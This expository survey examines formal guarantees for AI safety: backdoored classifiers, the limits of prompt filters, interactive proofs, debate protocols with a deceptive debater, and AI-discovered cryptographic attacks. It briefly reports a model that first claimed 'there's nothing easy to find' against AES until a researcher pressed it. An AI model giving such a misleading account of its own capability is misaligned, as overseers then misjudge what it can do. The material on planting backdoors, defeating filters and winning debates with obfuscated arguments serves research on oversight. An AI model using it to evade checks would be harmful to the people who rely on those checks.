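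Undetectable backdoors are a problem for anyone who wants to certify a network that somebody else trained. Suppose a training method always produced classifiers without adversarial examples, but a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to a backdoored classifier would then have an adversarial example, yet no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one. An efficient certification program that never issued a false certificate would have to reject the backdoored classifiers. It would also have to reject nearly all the robust ones, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two.

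The bank could run the network on several copies of each application, each with random noise added, and take the majority decision, as in randomized smoothing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found that this neutralises a backdoor if the bank knows how large a change the backdoor needs. But a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes. Training the network a little further may not help either, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

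### Filters that run faster than the model

Chatbot developers like filters that use much less computing power than the model, because the filters have to read every prompt. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make a prompt filter fail. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a known amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

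Under this assumption, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Producing the harmful prompts takes about as much computing as producing the harmless ones.

Two further theorems rule out every polynomial-time prompt filter, even one that runs for longer than the model, but they assume a model that cooperates with the attacker. In one, the model and the attacker share a secret key, and the proof assumes that one-way functions exist. In the other, the model has a public key that is also available to the filter, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption exists.

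Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filters that read the model's answers, including filters that run longer than the model. It too relies on time-lock puzzles, and it defines harm so that no efficient program can recognise it. They point out that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore more relevant to something like a complicated business plan, whose bad effects appear only later, than to plain weapon instructions.

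Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that developers cannot make an AI system safe with filters that see only its inputs and outputs. This conclusion goes further than the theorems, each of which shows only that some model defeats the filters. They accept that their model's behavior is contrived, but note that in 2016 thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had looked purely theoretical. The theorems are a good reason not to rely on a filter that has less computing power than the model it guards when nobody trusts the model's developer. They don't explain why existing filters fail, since attackers have beaten those by trial and error.

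The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues set this option aside because anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still need a reason to trust the filter. The trust problem is real, but a filter can be useful without being a good replacement, because recognising a dangerous request can take less skill than answering it well. A developer could also use a second copy of the same model as the filter, but this would make the computing bill much larger and wouldn't protect against a model that cooperates with attackers.

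### Removing a flaw without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a way to remove backdoors without first looking for them, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds two numbers and keeps the last six digits of the result. It is wrong on 15 per cent of sums, scattered at random, and one of them is 20 + 30. A user who needs that sum picks a random number, say 700,000, and asks the program for three other results:

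1. 20 + 700,000 = 700,020
2. 30 − 700,000 = 300,030, because the program counts round from zero to a million
3. 700,020 + 300,030 = 1,000,050, which leaves 50

The user never gives the program 20 + 30. The probability that all three results are right is about 0.85³, or 61 per cent. If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is right about 99 per cent of the time.

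Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to models in which an attacker has deliberately planted errors. They query the model on random inputs that look like ordinary ones, so a backdoor aimed at a particular input rarely affects the answers. Randomized smoothing lacks this protection because it queries the model only at points near the input. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the model's outputs at all of those points without noticeably changing its average accuracy.

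Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues don't assume that the trainer can be trusted, but their proofs do assume that the true answers lie close to a linear function of the input, a polynomial, or a function with a similarly simple structure, such as a shallow decision tree. The user then gets essentially the same answer whether or not the model had a backdoor. They call their results preliminary. With a chatbot, for example, nobody knows how to work out the answer to one chemistry question from the model's answers to random other questions.

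*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines when a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger as it arrives. In the paper's game, the attacker chooses a normal function and is then given a random input as the trigger. The attacker makes an altered version of the function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the normal function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

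A defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always win if ε is small enough relative to the VC dimension of the functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension measures how flexible these functions are by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. The defender's chance of failure is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the altered function differs on one input in a million, this product is 0.001. The defender wins by learning the function many times from small random samples, which rarely include an altered input, and comparing the majority prediction with the function's actual answer.

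Defenders with limited computing power can detect backdoors when the functions are easy to learn. For decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, checking an input takes no longer than running the tree once. But Christiano and colleagues proved, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for polynomial-size circuits, a class that includes almost anything a fast program can compute. Large neural networks are probably closer to such circuits than to decision trees. A defender with unlimited computing power could still catch many of these backdoors, so the attacker relies on detection being computationally hard.

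These replies all depend on a favourable task or a random trigger. A checker can get a much stronger guarantee by making the more powerful party prove its claims.

### Interactive proofs

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares an ordinary mathematical proof to a book, which readers check without being able to question the author. In an interactive proof, the checker, called the verifier, also asks the prover unpredictable questions. An honest prover must always be able to convince the verifier of a true claim. The proof system is sound if no prover, however powerful, can get a false claim accepted with more than a small stated probability.

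The sum-check protocol is the standard example. The prover claims to know the total of a polynomial g with v variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. With 30 variables there are 2^30 settings, or about a billion. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after dividing by p counts. The protocol has one round for each variable:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(X) with a single variable. An honest prover gets it by leaving the first variable as X and adding up g over all settings of the others.
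2. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number r below p and sets the first variable to r. The prover now has to show that the sum over the remaining variables is s(r).

After the last round, every variable has a random value. The verifier calculates g at that single point and compares the result with the prover's final claim.

Suppose g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy and p = 101. The four settings of x and y to 0 or 1 give 0, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 11, but a cheating prover claims the total is 12. The honest polynomial for the first round is 5X + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, so the cheater sends 6X + 3 instead, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. The verifier picks r = 10. The cheater's polynomial gives 63 there, while the true sum is 53, so the cheater now has to defend the false value 63. In the second round it sends 13Y + 25, which passes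 the check because 25 + 38 = 63. The verifier picks 4. The cheater's polynomial gives 77, but g(10, 4) is 72, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The cheater escapes only if a random number falls where the false polynomial and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree d or less agree at no more than d points, so the chance of this is at most d/p in each round. Over all v rounds,

Pr [ the verifier accepts a false total ] ≤ vd/p

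For 30 variables, degree 3 and a prime close to 2^61, the bound is 90 / 2^61, or about 2^-54.5, which is roughly one chance in 25 million billion. The verifier reads about 120 numbers and evaluates g once, while computing the total directly would take a billion evaluations.

This bound needs no hardness assumption, because the prover must send each polynomial before the verifier picks the next number, and no amount of computing can predict a truly random choice. The protocol therefore protects a weak verifier from an unbounded attacker, as long as the verifier keeps its random numbers secret until they are needed.

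Sum-check can help verify much more than sums. According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it takes exponential time. GKR, a later protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, applies sum-check to a calculation layer by layer. Its honest prover needs only polynomial time. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and the number of layers, so checking a calculation with a trillion steps in a thousand layers takes a small fraction of the work of running it.

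A customer could use such a protocol to make a company prove that it ran the agreed training method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest this as a defence against their own backdoors. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, which the company could otherwise tamper with. Such a proof would hardly help a customer who hired the company for its expertise and has no training method to specify.

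### Arguments and the Fiat–Shamir step

An argument is a proof system that is sound only against polynomial-time provers. This weaker guarantee reduces the work of checking. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives both proofs and an argument for the same class of calculations. The number of rounds grows with the depth of the calculation in the proofs but is fixed in the argument.

In the argument, the prover first sends a short hash of all its answers, and the verifier then asks to see a few of them. A prover who could find two sets of answers with the same hash could choose between them after learning which answers the verifier wants to see. The argument is safe only if the prover lacks the computing power to do this. A developer who uses arguments to check an AI system therefore assumes that the system can't break the hash function.

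Most practical systems also remove the conversation, so that the prover can publish one file for anyone to check later. They usually do this with the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover calculates each of the verifier's "random" numbers by hashing everything sent so far. In a live conversation, every failed attempt exposes a cheating prover to the verifier. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can try false polynomials in private, look at the number the hash function returns for each, and publish only an attempt that works.

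In the example with a prime near 2^61, each hash gives the cheater a chance of up to 3/2^61, so a successful forgery takes about 2^61/3 hashes on average, or roughly 770 million billion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second would need about 24 years, and a thousand such computers would need about nine days. The chance was negligible in conversation, but a company or a government could afford to run this search. A larger prime solves this problem, because with p near 2^128 the same search takes about 2^126 hashes.

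*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack that a larger prime does not stop. Cryptographers had proved Fiat–Shamir sound for a random oracle, the idealised hash function from the RSA proof. Researchers had also deliberately designed protocols that failed with every real hash function. Khovratovich and colleagues instead attacked GKR, a standard and widely studied protocol, and made its verifier accept proofs of false statements.

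The attack weakens Koblitz and Menezes's defence of the random oracle, which was that only artificial schemes had ever failed. The attack is still somewhat artificial, because the attacker gets to write the program whose output the proof concerns. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, calls the result exciting in theory but still "highly contrived" and unlikely to break real systems. But *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025), on a cryptography engineering blog, warns that ideal models can create confidence in schemes that are completely insecure. The worry is greater with AI, because an untrusted system that writes its own programs and then proves things about them would have the freedom this attack requires. A verifier can avoid the problem by interacting with the prover throughout the proof and picking its own random numbers.

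### Models that prove their own answers

An AI system can act as the prover. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to do this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

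A proof that a model has found the greatest common divisor of two numbers can be very short. Suppose the numbers are 212 and 159, and the model answers 53. The verifier can check that 53 divides both numbers. If the model also supplies the multipliers 1 and −1, the verifier can check that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides this difference, so no common divisor is larger than 53.

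With high probability, a well-trained model of this kind answers a random input correctly and proves its answer. Amit and colleagues stress that the verifier's soundness covers every input and every model. This matters because attackers choose their inputs. An adversarial example might stop the model from proving its answer, but it has only a small, stated probability of making the verifier accept a wrong one. This guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power if the verifier uses a proof, but only against polynomial-time provers if it uses an argument.

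The difficulty is writing the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models rely on verifiers and proof systems designed by hand. People can design these for arithmetic and for software with a precise specification. But nobody has written a program that decides whether medical advice is sound, so a model cannot yet prove the soundness of its medical advice this way.

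### Debates with a human judge

For tasks like medical advice, the final check has to be a person's judgement. Theorists treat that judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Shamir's theorem fails once a calculation includes calls to an arbitrary oracle, so ordinary interactive proofs don't carry over to these tasks.

Chen and colleagues recover guarantees for robust calculations, where the result stays the same even if a small share of the human answers are wrong. Suppose a result survives any 5 per cent of the answers being wrong. A prover who wants to change it has to falsify more than 5 per cent of them, and a verifier who puts 100 randomly chosen questions to a person will miss every false answer less than 0.6 per cent of the time. Without robustness, one false answer could change the result, and the verifier might have to check every answer.

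Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed another approach in 2018, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, each trying to win. The judge has little to read if the debaters are powerful enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation made of s simple logical steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step, and her opponent, Bob, points to one that is wrong. The judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for a calculation with a billion steps. Most of these bits identify the step Bob has chosen, and the last three give its inputs and its output.

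This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems don't, and an honest debater might lose because it can't do the necessary work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore requires that the honest debater run in polynomial time and still win against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper's protocol works for any argument that a person could have checked step by step, given enough time. If the argument has T steps, the debaters do work proportional to about T log T, and the person judges a fixed number of steps, however large T is.

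People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second version of the protocol treats each human answer as random. For example, Alice might leave a study out of a review of research on caffeine and learning, claiming that three in four raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the organisers ask human raters and compare the result with Alice's figure. The number of ratings needed grows as K², where K measures how strongly the final conclusion depends on small changes in the probabilities of the raters' answers.

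A fixed number of ratings can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol's constants require about 20 million ratings to settle one disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did not try to minimise this number, and a computer-checked version of their proof uses different constants. But as it stands, the theorem gives an asymptotic guarantee, and the protocol needs too many ratings for any developer to use.

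The protocol also requires Alice to write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, and both debaters to predict human judgements very accurately. Writing out the whole argument may be impractical for a large piece of work, so in a recursive debate Alice instead divides her claim into a few sub-claims. The debaters then divide one of these again, and continue until they reach something a person can judge.

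### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Recursive debate has a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice says that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two secret primes. Bob knows from a fast test that she is wrong. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these ten statements is false, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number, and RSA relies on that being hard. Alice may not know where the flaw is either. She wins most of the time because Bob has to guess which statement is false.

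*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the false sub-claim to estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate that she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth and she earns little for pointing this out.

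An honest argument has to be stable to win the debate. Suppose Alice defends a conclusion by saying that most of 99 published papers support it. If she says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong before the majority changes. If she says that 50 do, one mistake is enough. The number ρ measures this sensitivity, and is about 4 when she claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. An unstable argument loses even if it is correct, which makes the debate less useful but doesn't let false claims through.

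The theorem compares the debaters' computing power instead of fixing a limit for each. An honest Alice who can answer every sub-question earns at least a certain score, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If Alice is dishonest, there is a Bob who holds her average score to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin η. For sub-claims in groups of q, questions of n bits and m levels of division, Bob's work in calls to Alice is proportional to

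q × 2^(3q) × n × m² / η²

Bob can need far more computing than Alice, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the requirement as only slightly more, which is true of its growth rate. In an example with three sub-claims at a time, questions of 1,000 bits and ten levels, ρ is 1.5 if each claim rests on a majority of three true sub-claims, and an honest Alice earns at least 0.012. The margin has to be well below that. With a margin of 0.001, Bob needs about 150 trillion calls to Alice, before counting a constant factor. The proof gives this as an upper limit. A trained Bob might do well with far fewer calls, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

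An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main proof. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee (*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Bob can object if Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks one of her sub-claims at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument without knowing which sub-claim is false. In the case of 66 papers, if Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least 17 of the 66 are wrong, and Bob picks one of those about a quarter of the time.

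After m levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^m, whatever Alice's computing power. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions are enough to catch a false claim 99 per cent of the time. Checking every sub-claim would take 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, human judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. In this example, if every level of the argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, any checker who is right 90 per cent of the time needs more than 800 judgements.

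The guarantees differ in whom they restrict and in what they take for granted.

| | Limit on a dishonest system | What the honest side needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-proving model** | None for proofs, polynomial time for arguments | A model that has learned to prove its answers | Someone can write a verification program |
| **Doubly-efficient debate** | None | About T log T work for an argument of T steps | A person could judge every step of the written argument |
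| **Prover-estimator debate** | Alice's strategies come from a fixed class, and Bob may use far more computing | An Alice who can answer every sub-question | A stable argument exists, and the guarantee is an average over questions |
| **Li and colleagues' debate** | None | An Alice who can answer every sub-question | A stable argument exists, and the guarantee covers each question |

### What the person at the end has to judge

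Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two systems with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. Training is supposed to produce these conditions by rewarding each system for beating the other. The theorems cover only the case where Bob plays well, and the developer has to make sure that he does. If Bob's training has gone wrong in the same way as Alice's, he may miss her mistakes, or notice them and not point them out.

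All the debate theorems also depend on the person's answer to the last question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that classical theory assumes a verifier who performs every check exactly, while human reviewers make mistakes. The organisers can manage random mistakes by asking several people, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous because a dishonest Alice could divide her claim into steps that people are known to misjudge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed debates with a judge who makes such mistakes as an open problem in 2023.

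Someone first has to state a claim that a program can check or a person can judge piece by piece, such as "this program sorts any list correctly" or "most of these 99 papers support the conclusion". As with guaranteed safe AI, the guarantee covers only that claim. A chatbot developer would like to prove that no prompt will ever produce a harmful answer, but that claim covers more prompts than anyone could list, and nobody has found a way to break it down into questions a person could answer.

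## Do hardness assumptions hold against AI systems that do cryptanalysis?

Even when a claim can be split into checkable pieces, the check often assumes that the AI system cannot forge a signature or break a hash function. The main evidence for such assumptions is that people have tried and failed to break them. In 2026 AI systems became good at cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break ciphers and signatures, and found attacks that experts had missed.

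### Sixty hours against HAWK

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, found a much faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had already survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a NIST competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Experts had thought that recovering a private key for HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, would take 2^64 steps. The new attack takes 2^38, about 67 million times fewer.

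HAWK's public key is a disguised description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the private key undoes the disguise. Earlier research had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice if they could find one efficiently. Nobody had established whether this was possible for HAWK's lattice until Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. Of the two copies of the model that looked into the idea, one dismissed it as infeasible, but the other made it work and the two eventually agreed. The researcher supervising them was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management.

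The weak point was therefore already in the literature, but no one had followed it up. Two years of review was weaker evidence than it seemed, probably because few people had the time to pursue every such lead. An attacker with $100,000 can now pay to have those leads pursued.

Cryptographers expect some candidates in these competitions to fail. In 2022, researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a laptop without help from AI. HAWK's failure was milder, because the number of steps in the new attack still grows exponentially with key size, and larger keys remain impractical to break. If an attack on a key of size n takes 2^(cn) steps, doubling n makes up for a discovery that halves c. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and doubling the keys removes much of it.

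### Why AES lost less

Mythos Preview also improved the best attack on a version of AES-128 cut from 10 rounds to 7. Such attacks save time by storing intermediate results in a huge table and looking them up later. The previous attack had to try 256 values of an unknown quantity and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try them. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with other savings the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall. It still needs 2^105 encrypted messages, which would take about 1.3 million years at a billion billion messages a second, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

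The first runs against AES failed. The model reported that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find", and a researcher had to tell it several times to look for new ideas. If the researcher had stopped there, Anthropic would have had a misleading record of a capable AI system failing to improve on human attacks. A failed search by an AI system is evidence about that model with those instructions and that budget.

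The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the method was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key.

Attacks on other ciphers improved more. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 steps. Anthropic reports an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and less than an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. Neither attack works on the full cipher.

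AES, LEA and Serpent are symmetric ciphers, in which both sides share one key. Their designers can make the scrambling as irregular as they like and add rounds until no known attack comes close to breaking the cipher. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction but hard to reverse without the private key. Such problems require structure, and cryptographers have found only a few suitable families of them. An attacker can sometimes exploit that structure, as happened with the symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Symmetric ciphers should therefore resist AI better than public-key schemes, although the LEA result shows that even they can lose a large part of their security margin at once.

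Adding security margin also takes less extra computation for a symmetric cipher. AES with a 256-bit key has 2^256 possible keys, compared with 2^128 for a 128-bit key, but encryption takes only about 40 per cent more work because it uses 14 rounds instead of 10. An attack that halved the exponent would still take 2^128 steps.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The solver must find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule or show that none exists.

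Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps. Better methods take about 1.3^n, which for 100 switches means a few hundred billion steps instead of 2^100. But each extra switch still multiplies the work by a fixed factor. According to the hypothesis, this is unavoidable, because for some number c greater than 1, no algorithm can solve every such puzzle in c^n steps. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that, for every c greater than 1, takes fewer than c^n steps once n is large enough. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed the result. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version of the proof completely unreadable, and that he and Paturi joined a group that produced a clearer one.

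Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to prove that many other problems have no fast algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, points out that these proofs all now start from a false premise. They are still valid, since their conclusions would follow if the premise were true, but they no longer show how hard a problem is. A safety guarantee based on a reduction could fail in the same way, even if its proof contains no mistakes.

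Szeider also calculated how large a puzzle must be before the new algorithm does more than try every setting. For the version that achieves the speed stated in the main theorem, the puzzle must have at least 2^131071 switches or rules. No computer could store such a puzzle, because the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. On any puzzle that someone could write down, the algorithm is slower than existing methods.

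The refutation does affect the earlier assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, which Garg and colleagues need to make the signature in their classifier very short. If each bit of a function's output depends on only three bits of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is a puzzle with one switch per input bit, and the new algorithm solves it in less than exponential time. Most one-way functions in practical use are more complicated, and expressing one as a puzzle takes an extra switch for nearly every step of the calculation. A function with 256 input bits and 100,000 steps becomes a puzzle with about 100,000 switches. An algorithm whose running time is slightly less than exponential in the number of switches can still be far slower than trying all 2^256 inputs, so the refutation does not disprove the general assumption.

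### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

A month later Anthropic published a result with a similar gap between theory and practice, but about cryptography that people already use. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on module lattices. These consist of k blocks (k is called the rank), each with a regular algebraic structure of size n (the degree). The structure makes the schemes efficient. Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm that solves certain module-lattice problems in

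n^O(log n)

steps when k is fixed. The O means that the exponent is at most some constant C times log n. With logarithms to base 2, the cost is

n^(C log n) = 2^(C (log n)^2)

If C were 1 and n were about a million, this would be 2^400 steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for an algorithm that takes 2^n. This growth is called quasi-polynomial because it is faster than any fixed power of n but much slower than exponential.

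At the sizes used in practice, whether the attack is feasible depends on the constant C. Both standards have n = 256, so log n is 8. With C = 1 the formula gives 2^64 steps, which a government could run on ordinary computers, but with C = 16 it gives 2^1024. The actual number is on the scale of the second figure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose members include cryptographers who saw the results two weeks before publication, used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations, but still far too many to carry out.

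Designers of these schemes also keep n at 256 and add blocks to get more security, whereas the new attack's advantage appears as n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, adds that no standardised lattice scheme has a degree above 1,024.

The table compares the four results. For each, the growth rate could have changed without changing the computation needed at realistic sizes, or vice versa.

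| Result | How the cost of attack grows | Cost at sizes people use or study |
|---|---|---|
| **HAWK** | Still exponential, with about half the exponent | Down from 2^64 to 2^38 for HAWK-256 |
| **7-round AES** | Does not apply, because the cipher has fixed sizes | 200 to 800 times lower, and full AES unaffected |
| **Exponential Time Hypothesis** | From exponential to less than exponential | No change below 2^131071 switches and rules |
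| **Module lattices** | Quasi-polynomial on a quantum computer | No change, because the new attack needs far more than 2^1000 operations |

HAWK is still secure in the asymptotic sense, since no polynomial-time attack on it is known, yet HAWK-256 is broken. Cryptographers now have less reason to trust how the security of the lattice standards grows as parameters increase, but nobody can break those standards with less computation than before. Even the quasi-polynomial attack is consistent with a claim limited to polynomial-time attackers, and contradicts only stronger claims, such as the claim that every quantum attack on these lattices takes close to exponential time.

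Asymptotic attacks are still a warning, because the first version of an algorithm is rarely the best. CIRG expects the module-lattice attack to improve soon and considers it an open question whether the improvements will extend to practical schemes. Other researchers have already used the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to build attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

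### Lattices that held up

The same research made some assumptions more credible. Anthropic reported no better attack, by quantum or ordinary computers, on mainstream schemes that use unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic regularity that the quantum algorithm exploits. It also found no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream structured schemes. Other results in its papers strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG regards all this as meaningful evidence that mainstream unstructured schemes will withstand quantum computers. A designer who chooses these schemes for their better-supported assumption has to accept slower or bulkier cryptography.

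The value of a failed search as evidence depends on how much effort went into it, as the first AES runs showed. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. With those details, others could compare failed attempts and repeat them. At present, most published accounts describe successful searches.

### Five possible worlds

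None of these results settles whether P equals NP. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not make P equal to NP. The hypothesis is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so it can be false while P and NP still differ.

Proving that P and NP differ wouldn't prove that cryptography is secure either. Impagliazzo explained why in 1995 by describing five worlds, any of which might be ours. The right-hand column shows what each world would mean for guarantees about AI systems.

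| World | What is true there | Guarantees that could still hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmica** | P = NP, or something nearly as strong, so answers that are quick to check are quick to find | Certificates and proofs that need no hardness assumption |
| **Heuristica** | Some problems are hard in the worst case, but randomly drawn ones are easy | The same as in Algorithmica |
| **Pessiland** | Randomly drawn problems can be hard, but one-way functions don't exist | Perhaps computational robustness as well, which Garg and colleagues left open |
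| **Minicrypt** | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Also signatures and shared-key ciphers, and with them signed inputs and secure Bloom filters |
| **Cryptomania** | Public-key encryption exists | Also private messages between people who have never shared a key |

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. Making a key requires randomly generating a hard problem together with its solution. This can't be done in Heuristica or Pessiland, so Minicrypt is the first world where cryptography is possible.

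Internet security mostly assumes Cryptomania, but many guarantees about AI systems need only weaker assumptions. Signed payments and signed medical scans, for example, need only digital signatures, which use public keys but exist even in Minicrypt. NIST has standardised a signature scheme, SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions. Advances in attacking lattice problems or older public-key problems such as factoring don't affect developers who use it, though its signatures are longer.

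Impagliazzo defined his worlds by what polynomial-time algorithms can do, and a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to run. A proof that we live in Algorithmica, the world where P = NP, might therefore leave every cipher as hard to break in practice as before.

### Unnamed weaknesses in deployed cryptography

HAWK was only a candidate, and the published attack on AES covered three fewer rounds than the full cipher. The US government has since disclosed that AI also found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners and suppliers of systems that handle classified information to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).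 In a joint statement with two other US cybersecurity bodies, the NSA assessed that recent advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They added that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. NIST (2026) had assessed those papers two days earlier and remained confident in its standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery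 "new" and "valid".

None of these statements names an algorithm. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) notes that the agencies also did not disclose how much security the affected algorithms had lost or what an attack would cost. A concrete guarantee needs both figures. A bank that relies on digital signatures has learned that some cryptography is weaker than it seemed, but it can't recalculate its own risk. Outsiders have tried to infer the missing details from the list of algorithms that the NSA wants operators to look for, but Hurst thinks the public wording is not enough to tell whose inference is right.

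Keeping the details secret gives defenders time, but it also makes other hardness assumptions harder to assess. If the most capable attackers are models inside a few companies, and those companies withhold their most serious findings, outsiders can't tell an unbroken cipher from one with an unpublished break. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who could explain the situation are staying quiet.

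Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. She argues that confidence in a system should come from its ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new attacks, and she recommends choosing key sizes that allow for AI-driven improvements. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But the HAWK case supports her view that attacking schemes early strengthens cryptography, because Anthropic found the flaw before anyone had deployed the scheme.

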